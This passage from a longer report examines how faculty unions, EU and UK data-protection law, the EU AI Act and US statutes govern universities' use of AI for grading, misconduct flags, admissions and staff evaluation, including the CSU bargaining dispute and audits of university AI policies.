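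On 14 December 2015, the faculty of Rutgers' School of Arts and Sciences passed a resolution against using the Academic Analytics database for tenure, promotion or the division of resources between departments (The Daily Targum's *Professors seek to stop use of Academic Analytics in tenure process*, 2016). David Hughes, the union's president, warned of "career-ending errors" (Academe Blog's *Rutgers faculty opposes use of big data in academic and employment decisions*, 2015). In May 2016, the Graduate School's faculty voted 114 to 2 for similar limits on using the database in resource decisions and demanded to see their own profiles by September (Inside Higher Ed's *Rutgers Graduate School faculty takes a stand against Academic Analytics*).

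Edwards told the council that Rutgers was not using the data to evaluate individual staff, and that the committee reviewing promotions could not see it. But he thought it might help choose between equally qualified candidates for senior posts, and that deans might use it when deciding whom to try to retain. He expected to give academics access to their data soon, but said the university had too few staff to correct it, so academics would have to report errors to the company.

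The union proposed a memorandum barring the data from decisions on reappointment, promotion, tenure and pay, but the administration refused to sign it. By early 2016, the union had plenty of support but no signed limit on the database. With a signed memorandum, an academic could have shown that a later dean who consulted the index in a tenure case had broken a rule, but Edwards had only described what Rutgers was doing at the time.

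### The Sacramento State chatbots and the settlement of March 2026

The California union had more success at Sacramento State, one of CSU's 22 campuses. On 10 October 2024, a union representative emailed Mark Hyde, who handled labour relations there, to object to a chatbot for students in a mental health crisis. The union represents CSU's counsellors, and she warned that it would treat the bot as outsourcing. Sixteen minutes later, Hyde replied that the campus's chief AI officer, Alexander Sidorkin, had not released any such bot. He added that the university had to bargain with the union before anyone used a bot that did union members' work.

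Sidorkin denies ever building one. In CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*, he says he only recommended ChatGPT to students who could not find a counsellor. In January 2025, he did offer to turn lecturers' course materials into tutoring bots. The union objected, and campus leaders told him to withdraw the offer and shut down the bots that some lecturers were already testing. The union also says that, after it complained, the university stopped using a third bot, which interpreted the union's contract and sometimes got it wrong.

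The union filed a charge over the bots on 20 February 2025. California State University (2025) told the labour board that it had nothing to negotiate. It said that it had halted the counselling plan before anyone carried it out, that the union had never asked to bargain over the plan, and that the union did not represent tutors. But the union's Sacramento chapter says in the California Faculty Association's *Protecting our Jobs from AI!* that it tried to negotiate and that administrators refused.

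The two sides settled in March 2026. CalMatters reports that Sacramento State agreed to meet and confer with the union before using "autonomous programs or bots" whose "primary purpose" was to do its members' work or evaluate faculty. The union chapter says administrators must also notify it of plans for AI that would affect its members' work, and had to list all existing uses of AI by the end of May. The chapter claims the labour board ruled in its favour, but CalMatters mentions only a settlement and a withdrawn complaint, neither of which gives other campuses a ruling to rely on.

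The wording may not cover software that drafts marks for a lecturer to approve, which is arguably not "autonomous", or a teaching platform with an AI feedback feature, which has other main purposes. The notice and the list could therefore be more useful to the union than the promise about bots, because the union can't ask to negotiate over a tool it doesn't know about. Lecturers in Texas had no comparable way to find out how administrators were searching their syllabuses.

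The union's objection to the tutoring bots took them away from lecturers who wanted them, whereas a lecturer who overrides a recommendation affects one case. Sidorkin, a union member who called the charge a mistake, says about 18 professors sent him materials on the first day. Those lecturers could still build their own chatbots with the ChatGPT accounts that CSU provides, as dozens at Sacramento State have done, so they lost only some convenient help.

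### Why a duty to negotiate is not a veto

To meet and confer means to negotiate in good faith, which does not oblige either side to agree. In some cases, the university has to negotiate only over how a decision affects staff, not over the decision itself. PERB's *April 2026 Board Decisions Summary* (2026) describes a case in which CSU reduced the number of vaccinations it required of students. The board confirmed that the union could bargain over the foreseeable effects on its members' health and safety, though it could not insist on bargaining over the policy itself.

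The union still lost because the board, following an appeal court's ruling, held that a union that knows of a decision has to show it had too little time to negotiate before the employer acted, and this union had not shown that. It had also turned down CSU's offer to discuss informally whether there was anything to negotiate. A union that hears of a new AI system should therefore ask to bargain promptly, name the effects it expects, such as extra hours spent checking marks, and accept an informal meeting if the employer offers one.

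The union's second charge is about how far this duty applies to AI. In February 2025, CSU announced a systemwide AI initiative, including an almost $17 million contract to give students and staff ChatGPT. The union argues that CSU should have negotiated first. The Daily Aztec's *California Faculty Association challenges CSU’s OpenAI partnership as a breach of contract* quotes Brian Dolber, who leads the union's work on AI, as saying that faculty wanted "a voice on how it's used". The union says management walked out of talks about it. A CSU spokesperson defended the initiative in general terms, telling Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*, that CSU was making sure its universities had the tools to lead in the "ethical and responsible use of AI".

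A hearing began in June 2026, and the California Faculty Association's *CFA's PERB Hearing on Management's AI Initiative Now Underway* said it would continue on 23 July. An administrative law judge then proposes a decision, which either side can appeal. The case appears to be undecided. Meanwhile, CSU has renewed the ChatGPT contract for three years at $13 million a year. Even if the union wins, the board may well order CSU to negotiate over how the initiative affects staff without making it give up ChatGPT.

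### What the two sides proposed on AI

The union got one of its demands from the state legislature instead. CalMatters' *SB 928* (2026) records that the bill became law on 27 August 2026. It requires every CSU faculty employee, and the instructor of record for every course, to be a person who meets the university's rules for the post. CSU took no position on the bill. The law would stop a campus from putting a chatbot in charge of a course, but it doesn't limit how much of the work AI can do. Patrick Oberle, a geographer at Sacramento State, worries that a campus will encourage lecturers to leave more marking to AI and then enlarge their classes. The law wouldn't prevent this, because each class would still have a human instructor of record.

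The union has sought broader limits in its contract. The table compares its position with California State University's *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a counterproposal dated 9 July.

| Issue | Union's proposal | CSU's counterproposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | An article in the contract | A memorandum of "aspirational" principles |
| Instructor of record | Must be a person | Must be a person |
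| Giving members' other work to AI | Banned | No ban |
| Using AI to evaluate or monitor staff | Banned | No ban, but AI may not "independently determine employment actions" |
| Disciplining staff for using or refusing AI | Not allowed, with exceptions such as jobs that require AI | Not allowed for that reason "by itself", with the same exceptions |

The first row affects all the others because CSU's memorandum states that it does not create new rights or obligations, so a lecturer might be unable to enforce even the parts that both sides accept. CSU says AI is changing too fast for a permanent contract article. That concern is reasonable, but CSU also rejected the union's proposal to reopen talks after any significant development in AI.

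The wording on employment actions is also weak. If a dean approved an AI's ranking of lecturers without reading their files, CSU could say that the AI had not decided independently. A new state law will bar employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss staff, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The union had already made some concessions. In April, the California Faculty Association (2026) wanted to keep a lecturer's use or refusal of AI out of all personnel decisions. By July, the two sides disagreed only over the words "by itself" in that clause, which would let a manager count a refusal as one reason among several.

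The union declared an impasse on the day CSU made this offer. World Journal's *勞資談判陷僵 加州州大恐爆大罷工* reports that in November, 97% of those who voted authorised a strike, although the union would not disclose the turnout. It adds that the last factfinding hearing was due on 10 December, to be followed by a report recommending how to resolve the dispute. KVCR's *Union representing California State University faculty set date for statewide strike* (2026) reports that strikes are to start at all 22 campuses in February. CSU said there was still a "meaningful opportunity" to narrow the differences and pointed to its tentative agreements with other unions.

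A strike gives the union more power than a duty to negotiate does, but AI is only one of its demands. It also wants higher pay, workload limits and better job protection for lecturers, and may have to choose among its demands. In November, Inside Higher Ed's *Labor Watch* (2026) listed the main disagreements as academic freedom, salaries and workload, but did not include AI.

### The Academic Senate's resolution

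The Academic Senate, a separate 53-member body that speaks for CSU's faculty, passed a resolution on AI on 5 November 2026. It asked CSU to use AI mainly for administrative tasks rather than concentrating on its use in teaching. It also requested a systemwide study of how AI affects learning, and help designing assessments that students cannot pass by using AI. Mehta notes in *Professors urge CSU system to use AI for admin work* that the Senate did not tell individual lecturers to stop experimenting with AI in their courses.

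The resolution is a request, so a lecturer could not file a grievance if CSU ignored it. But it lets academics ask whether students are learning, a question that fits poorly into bargaining over working conditions. The union could also cite it in negotiations as evidence of faculty opinion.

At the neighbouring University of California, the Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) calls for the academic senate to have authority over AI and for lecturers to have a right to opt out of AI tools in their classrooms. It also calls for senate committees to be able to comment on technology purchases that could affect academic work. This resembles the elected committee that the AAUP recommends, although a right to comment on purchases is weaker than a right to refuse them.

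### Who the agreements leave out

The Academic Senate's proposal could shift the risk from academics to administrative staff, whom the Senate does not represent. If CSU uses AI for more office work, the staff who now do that work will be most affected. They and academic advisers belong to a different union from the faculty, so the faculty union's contract would not protect an adviser who wanted to challenge a dropout-risk score. Staff outside any bargaining unit depend on university policy and the law.

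Contingent staff often have less protection even where a union represents them. The California union's members include lecturers on temporary contracts, and Rutgers AAUP-AFT's *Rutgers faculty oppose use of ‘big data’ in academic and employment decisions* lists part-time lecturers among the people the union represents. But a ban on AI evaluation is hard to enforce if the university can stop offering someone classes without giving a reason. The 2022–2026 contract at Rutgers University partly addresses this problem with a grievance procedure for non-tenure-track staff who are denied reappointment or promotion. Many contingent lecturers elsewhere have no union.

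Staff in the bargaining unit who don't pay dues have less influence over what the union asks for. Only members of the California Faculty Association can vote on whether to authorise a strike, according to the union's *Strike Authorization Vote* page.

Students do not take part in these negotiations, and their interests can differ from those of staff. A student who wants to talk to a human counsellor benefits if the union prevents outsourcing, but one who cannot get an appointment might prefer a chatbot to nothing. Many of the decisions discussed earlier, such as AI marks and misconduct flags, affect students more than staff. Students can still protest or sign petitions. By March 2026, more than 1,600 CSU students, alumni and faculty had asked the chancellor not to renew the ChatGPT contract, but CSU renewed it.

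## Legal rights to human review and explanation

Laws can give rights to anyone affected by an AI-based decision, including students and staff not covered by union agreements. The EU gives the broadest rights. Since 2018, people there have been able to challenge significant, fully automated decisions. A newer law also covers some decisions that a person makes with help from AI, but most of its duties don't start until December 2027.

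### What Article 22 of the GDPR covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to universities in the EU whenever they handle personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. A detector's score for a named student's essay is almost certainly personal data too, as is a prediction that she will drop out.

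Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, identifies three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. Rejecting an applicant or dismissing a lecturer would meet the third condition, but an automatic email suggesting a meeting with an adviser would not. Marks are harder to classify, since failing a final exam might well be significant but a low mark on a weekly quiz probably isn't.

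A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful, even if nobody complains, unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Even when one of these exceptions applies, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A university would struggle to use these exceptions for misconduct findings. The contract exception requires the automated decision to be necessary, which is hard to argue when lecturers can read the essays themselves. Consent must be freely given, and a student who has to accept the software to pass the course has little choice. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. If that became law, it would weaken the argument about necessity.

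Some GDPR rights don't depend on proving that a decision was automated. A student can ask for a copy of her personal data, including a detector report with her name on it, and the university normally has a month to reply. She can also ask it to correct inaccurate data, and complain to the national data protection authority for free. For most students the access request is the best place to start, because it may produce the evidence they need to use their other rights.

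### Can a university avoid Article 22 by adding a person?

The word "solely" in Article 22 GDPR seems to give universities an easy way to avoid the rule. If software rejects an applicant and an employee clicks "confirm", the university can say that a person made the decision. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that this wording has long been a concern.

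In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count as human review. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

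The SCHUFA ruling concerns a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts. A German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

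The CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, because "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's software produced that probability automatically, and according to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

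Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference because staff almost always followed the scores. That fairly describes the result, but the CJEU did not examine what the bank's employees did or say how thorough a review must be for a decision to stop counting as automated. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. A student would need to establish a similar fact about her university.

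### An invented case: the panel that always agrees

Suppose a university in the EU sends every essay that scores above 60% on an AI-writing detector to a misconduct panel. Last year the panel upheld all 120 cases it heard. A student whose essay scores 72% receives a zero and has to repeat the year. The penalty is clearly significant, so the dispute would be about whether the detector, rather than the panel, made the decision.

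She could argue that the panel's review was a token gesture, as Uber's review was. The 120 findings support this but don't prove it, so she would want to know how long the hearings lasted, whether the written reasons mentioned anything except the score, and whether any panel member had ever tried to dismiss a case. She would have a strong argument if the hearings took five minutes and the reasons were identical, but she would probably lose if the panel had found invented references in every essay.

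Her other argument is that the score itself was the decision, as in SCHUFA, because the panel drew strongly on it and every score above 60% led to a penalty. However, SCHUFA involved three parties, one of which held the information that OQ needed. A detector supplier often processes essays on the university's behalf, so the university is responsible for explaining the result. The student then doesn't face the gap in legal protection that worried the CJEU, and a judge might find it more natural to ask whether the panel really decided. The ruling would fit better if an independent company set the score and universities across the country relied on it.

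The CJEU set no percentage threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score. A panel that dismissed three of the 120 cases would look very dependent on the detector, while one that dismissed 40 would not, even though it might have rubber-stamped the other 80. A university that wants to be safe should be able to show what its panel looked at in each case, and a decision log would help it do so.

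If the student won, the university would have to withdraw the finding because it was made unlawfully. This would not prove the student innocent, and the university could start again with a panel that examined the essay properly.

### What the university has to explain

When a decision falls under Article 22, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on its ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, explains what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. One Austrian court had found that the assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, had not given an adequate explanation, and another had to decide what the company should do next.

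The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company's explanation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may help to say how far different data would have changed the result. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the information must also be concise and easily accessible.

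For example, in the dropout model described earlier, an unpaid bill and a failed course each raise the weighted sum *z*, and the university labels anyone with a predicted risk above 30% as high-risk.

| Student's record | *z* | Predicted risk | High-risk label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bill and failed course | −0.6 | 35% | Yes |
| Failed course only | −1.4 | 20% | No |
| Unpaid bill only | −1.2 | 23% | No |

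If the university automatically withdrew scholarships from students with this label, it could tell the first student that either change would have saved hers. She could then check whether she had really failed the course, or show that she had paid the bill.

An AI-writing detector's score is much harder to explain in this way. The university could rerun the detector with each section of the essay removed in turn and report how the score changed, but the student still wouldn't learn why her introduction raised it. If the university cannot give a more useful explanation, it should be wary of letting the score determine the outcome.

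An organisation cannot automatically refuse the request because it involves trade secrets. If it wants to withhold protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. This procedure, which Houston's teachers did not have, means that an independent body sees all the information even if a European student does not.

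### Which university systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. In education, these are deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone can access, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. In employment, they include choosing between job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring staff performance.

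Ranking applicants and marking or monitoring exams are therefore on the list. It is less clear whether the list covers AI-writing detectors used on coursework, because an essay written at home over three weeks is not obviously a test. A student could argue that the detector helps to evaluate learning outcomes if a high detector score can reduce her mark to zero. A dropout-risk score might qualify if it restricted which courses a student could take, but probably not if it only prompted an adviser to call her. If an EU university searched syllabuses as Texas A&M did, it would be similarly unclear whether it was monitoring courses or the people who teach them.

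A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it does only a minor or preparatory task and does not profile people. One of the Act's examples is software that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from her usual pattern. The supplier decides whether its product qualifies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but still requires the supplier to document that assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation.

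Since February 2025, the Act has banned universities from using AI to infer the emotions of students or staff, except for medical or safety reasons. If exam software claims to detect that a candidate is nervous, having a person review the result does not make its use lawful.

### What the Act requires for oversight and staff

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" it in any particular situation, and stop the system. One group in Faas and colleagues' study proposed an AI marking tool that would only let the examiner ask for another mark, which would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

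Article 26 sets out the university's own duties. It requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Training and authority correspond fairly well to knowledge and power, two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. Support could reasonably include time, so a university that allowed 15 seconds to check each AI mark would be open to criticism. But the article sets no minimum time or staffing, and leaves the university free to organise its own resources.

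These articles do not protect a lecturer from a manager who resents her overrides. If the university punished her for overriding a system, she could argue that she had no real authority over that system, but she would probably need employment law or a union agreement to challenge the punishment.

According to *Article 26*, a summary from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, universities must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since Madeleine waited six months for Australian Catholic University to clear her, and Newby sued Adelphi more than seven months after the finding. A student in the EU who wants to challenge a flag should ask the university right away to preserve the logs.

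Under the EU AI Act, universities will have to tell people when they use a high-risk AI system to make or assist decisions about them. They must also inform affected staff and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. The Act does not require universities to negotiate, but it permits existing or new national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers.

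Universities may also find it difficult to notify staff before a system is used. In *Governing Artificial intelligence in the Higher Education Sector*, a trade union research volume, Ponce Del Castillo (2026) reports that suppliers are building learning analytics, automated flagging and AI assistants into their core products by default, often without consultation. This limits what universities and unions can influence. If a teaching platform gains a flagging feature in an overnight update, the university may learn of it at the same time as its staff. It could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to deliver new AI features switched off. The volume's preface calls for staff to be meaningfully involved, although the Act guarantees them only information.

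The Act's training duty is already in force, but the European Union has weakened it. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to help staff develop it. A university could probably comply by offering a reasonable course, even if the people reviewing misconduct flags learned little from it.

Two other changes could help in cases like Robin Pocornie's. In exceptional cases, and only where strictly necessary, universities may now process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias in high-risk systems, which could make it easier to test whether exam software fails more often for students with darker skin. Bodies that enforce equality law can now obtain documents kept under the Act through the national authority that supervises AI products. The Dutch institute that heard Pocornie's complaint could not examine the supplier's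 own investigation. The new power would help in such a case only if the relevant document were kept under the Act.

### Does the delay to December 2027 affect Article 86?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on high-risk AI. The right applies when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The person can then ask the university for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

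Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made "on the basis of" an AI output, even if the AI did not act alone. An applicant whose file a committee had genuinely considered could therefore ask what part the AI's ranking played. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects this right to have limited practical impact because it remains secondary to the GDPR's. Article 86 does apply only where EU law does not already provide the same right, but the GDPR right concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, and most universities keep a person involved.

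On the plain text of the EU AI Act, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the start date is not entirely clear. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from that date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover, and the amending regulation does not change it.

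A university could object that no system is legally high-risk yet, because Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

The other, stronger objection rests on the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was already on the market before the high-risk duties begin, the Act applies to its suppliers and users only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts almost every system that universities use today from Article 86. The exemption applies to the product rather than to each purchase, so a university that bought its first licence in 2029 could still benefit if the supplier had sold the same design in 2025. For systems intended for public authorities, the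 exemption ends on 2 August 2030, which should help students at many public universities.

A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the European Union explains it mainly as a way to let suppliers keep selling existing products without new certification. AI suppliers also redesign their products often, and a significant change would end the exemption early. Until a court decides, someone refused a place in 2026 or 2027 can cite Article 86 in her request, but she should also ask for her personal data under the GDPR in the same letter because Article 86 may not apply.

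### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

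This addresses the nominal reviewer more directly than the word "solely" does. In the invented case, the student would not need to argue that the detector's score was itself the decision. She could focus on what the panel did, and the university could not rely only on the fact that three people had met. But the Act does not say how much involvement is meaningful. Ministers can make regulations that settle this for particular kinds of decision. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

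Once a decision counts as automated, the UK rules are weaker than the EU's. The EU prohibits such decisions by default, while the UK now generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. The UK keeps tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The university must tell the student about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the panel had approved the flag without properly reviewing it, she could demand a proper review, but could not necessarily have the finding annulled just because it was automated.

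She can also complain under data protection law that nobody meaningfully considered her case. This avoids part of the problem of academic judgment, because the complaint is about how the university reached the finding. Since June 2026, universities have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. If the reply is unsatisfactory, she can complain to the Information Commissioner, the UK regulator.

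### Why US students and staff have fewer options

The United States has no general federal right to human review of an automated decision. Public university students and some staff can rely on constitutional due process, as the cases from Minnesota and Houston showed. Other rights come from narrower laws.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers universities that receive federal education funding, including most private ones. These universities must let students inspect their education records within 45 days of a request. Students can also ask the university to correct inaccurate or misleading records. If it refuses, they are entitled to a hearing conducted by someone without a direct interest in the outcome.

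Students can use a FERPA hearing to correct a wrongly recorded grade, but not to argue that the teacher should have given a better one. The law's sponsors explained this limit when Congress amended it in 1974, and a federal appeals court took the same approach in *Tarka v. Cunningham* (1990). If an AI gives an essay 81 and someone types 18 into the record, the student can use the hearing to have the mistake corrected. If the AI gives a good essay 18 and the lecturer accepts it, the record is accurate and the student has to use the university's own appeal procedure.

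A false misconduct flag raises the same difficulty, because a file that records a detector score of 84% may be accurate even if the student wrote every word. FERPA can still help her see the report if the university has kept it, and if she loses a hearing, she can have her own statement placed with the record. If the university ignores these duties, she can complain to the Department of Education, but she cannot sue under FERPA because the Supreme Court ruled out such suits in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002).

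California's 2026 law against relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss staff is closer to the European approach, and the same objection about reviewers who are only nominal applies to it. Whether it binds a public university depends on how it defines "employer". California courts generally do not apply employment statutes to public bodies unless the wording clearly includes them. The state constitution also gives the University of California a degree of independence that California State University lacks. A lecturer at either should check the definition before relying on the law.

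State discrimination law gives them a stronger basis for a challenge, because it covers the state as an employer. California regulations in force since 1 October 2025 apply it to automated systems used in employment and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, compared with a minimum of six months for logs under the EU's AI Act. However, the regulations help only someone who can connect a decision to discrimination, and they do not provide a general right to have a person reconsider it.

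Colorado passed an act in 2024 covering important decisions about education and employment. It would have given people affected by an adverse decision the reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 and then worked on replacing it, so anyone in Colorado should check the current text before citing the 2024 version.

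### Who can ask for what

| Who | What they can ask for | From whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, applicants and staff in the EU | A copy of their personal data, including scores and flags | The university | May 2018 |
| People in the EU subject to a permitted, solely automated decision | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision | The organisation responsible for the decision, which may be the one that produced the score | May 2018 |
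| People in the EU subject to a solely automated decision | An explanation of how it used their data | The same organisation | May 2018, clarified by the CJEU in February 2025 |
| People in the EU affected by a decision based on high-risk AI | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The university | 2 August 2026 on the plain text, but open to dispute, especially for existing systems |
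| University staff in the EU and their representatives | Notice before the employer uses high-risk AI at work | The university | 2 December 2027, later for some existing systems |
| Staff in the EU who oversee high-risk AI | Training, authority and support | The university | 2 December 2027, later for some existing systems |
| People in the UK subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | The university | 5 February 2026 |
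| Students at US universities with federal education funding | Access to their records and a hearing on whether they are accurate, but not on whether a grade was deserved | The university | Already in force |
| Staff in California | A disciplinary or dismissal decision that does not rely only on AI | Their employer, if the law's definition includes it | When the 2026 law takes effect |

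## How staff could monitor a system: the AAUP proposal and an audit of 79 universities

Most of the legal rights in the last table help one person at a time. A student in the EU may learn why a system flagged her, but not how often it wrongly flags other people, and her university may not know either. A committee of staff and students could find this out if it had records of everything the system did. The AAUP wants US universities to elect committees that could do this, but what universities currently publish suggests that many are far from having this kind of oversight.

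### What 79 universities publish about AI

Teleki and colleagues measured how easily an outsider could find a university's rules on AI and the ways to question them. In December 2025, they gathered links to official web pages at 79 US universities and colleges. Three paid annotators per university looked for 11 items, spending at most five minutes on each. The items covered definitions and citation (two), support for teaching staff (four), feedback (three) and AI detectors (two). The feedback items were a faculty committee on AI policy, a student committee, and a published record of changes to the policy.

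An annotator gave an item one point if the pages clearly covered it, half a point if they partly covered it, and nothing if it was absent, unclear or contradictory. The researchers averaged the points within each of the four areas, then combined the areas using weights. Their main ranking weights each area by its number of items, so a university's score is the percentage of the 33 available points it earned. The University of New Hampshire scored highest, with 27 points, or 82%. Creighton University and the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth scored lowest, with 9 points each. Universities of every type and size did better on rules and staff guidance than on feedback and detectors.

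An average like this can hide a missing safeguard. A university could score zero on both detector items, get full marks on the other nine, and still tie for first place. One of the detector items matters a great deal to an accused student, because it covers whether a misconduct finding requires human review and cannot rest on a detector alone. But the main results combine it with an item on whether the university restricts detectors or warns against them, so they don't show how many universities require a review. A warning is much weaker than a required review. Saint Louis University tells staff that detectors can misidentify text, which encourages lecturers to be careful but doesn't oblige anyone to recheck a flag. Nova Southeastern University pointed staff to a detector called ZeroGPT and repeated the company's claim of at least 99% accuracy.

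The ranking of individual universities deserves little weight. The annotators agreed only weakly on individual items, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Teleki and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that a university's pages are unclear, which is partly fair, but someone with five minutes can also miss a clear page. The researchers chose the universities for variety rather than at random, and they looked only at public pages, so a university may have safeguards behind a login. The gap between guidance and safeguards is more credible than any one rank because it appeared in every group, although internal pages might well contain more procedures than public ones.

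The audit also provides little information about systems that judge staff, since it left out human resources, admissions and departmental pages. Texas A&M University came 14th with 70%, while the university system it belongs to was preparing to use AI to screen courses. Universities get credit in the audit for having a committee on AI policy, but they can have one without consulting it. Texas A&M has an AI council, and one of the university's professors said nobody had asked the council's members about the tool for searching syllabuses.

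*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) applied a stricter test to five universities in Western Australia, including Edith Cowan. Poudyal wrote 15 scenarios and searched 133 public documents for an answer to each. An answer had to identify, among other things, someone with the authority to decide and a procedure the affected person could follow. If one essential part was missing, the case counted as unresolved, however good the other parts were.

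Of the 75 combinations of university and scenario, the documents settled six and left 14 to someone with properly defined discretion. The other 55 had no adequate answer. In 50 cases, the documents named a responsible role only in general terms, without adequate criteria or a process for deciding. The documents provided an answer in 16 of 25 cases where AI only assisted a person, four of 25 where a person delegated a task to AI, and none where AI acted largely on its own.

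Some of the scenarios were unusual, such as an AI representing a student in an appeal, so 55 out of 75 probably overstates how often staff would get stuck today. Poudyal also coded every case alone. Still, the 50 cases suggest that making a committee responsible for AI achieves little unless the university also says what the committee can decide, and on what grounds.

### The AAUP's elected committee

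The AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) recommends a committee of faculty, staff and students, with each group electing its own members. This form of shared governance includes more than academics. For example, an adviser who works with dropout-risk scores could vote for a representative on the committee, although she has no vote for a faculty senate.

Before a purchase, the committee would have access to the whole process, push for an assessment of the system's likely effects, and be able to "meaningfully challenge" the decision. Once the system was in use, the committee would evaluate how the university and the supplier used the data, and the university would pay for this work. The committee would also need a way to enforce its conclusions. The AAUP gives the example of a university agreeing to cancel the contract for any system that the committee finds "harmful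 or unhelpful".

The committee would therefore have more power after a purchase than before it. Beforehand it could only challenge the purchase, but a promise to cancel on its finding would later give it something close to a veto. "Unhelpful" is also a vague standard. The committee might find a tutoring bot unhelpful because most lecturers ignore it, even if the few who use it value it highly. The university and the committee would do better to agree in advance on what counts as harm and how to measure it.

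The AAUP also wants individual staff to be able to see and correct the data that teaching platforms and monitoring systems collect about them. If a university based an appointment decision even partly on inaccurate or biased data, staff could hold it responsible for adjusting the decision. The proposal would protect them from retaliation for using these rights. At Rutgers, most of the academics surveyed had never seen their figures in a productivity database, so access alone would have been a large improvement.

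The proposal is inconsistent about whether managers may use such data. The AAUP first says that decisions on hiring, tenure, promotion or dismissal should not rely "primarily or exclusively" on AI, and that whoever decides must check the findings independently and give the lecturer the data. A few lines later, it says that data from these technologies cannot be the basis for such decisions. The first version is easier to defend, since a total ban might also exclude a simple count of courses taught. But as with every rule against relying on AI alone, a manager can always say that she considered something else.

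### The surveys behind the proposal

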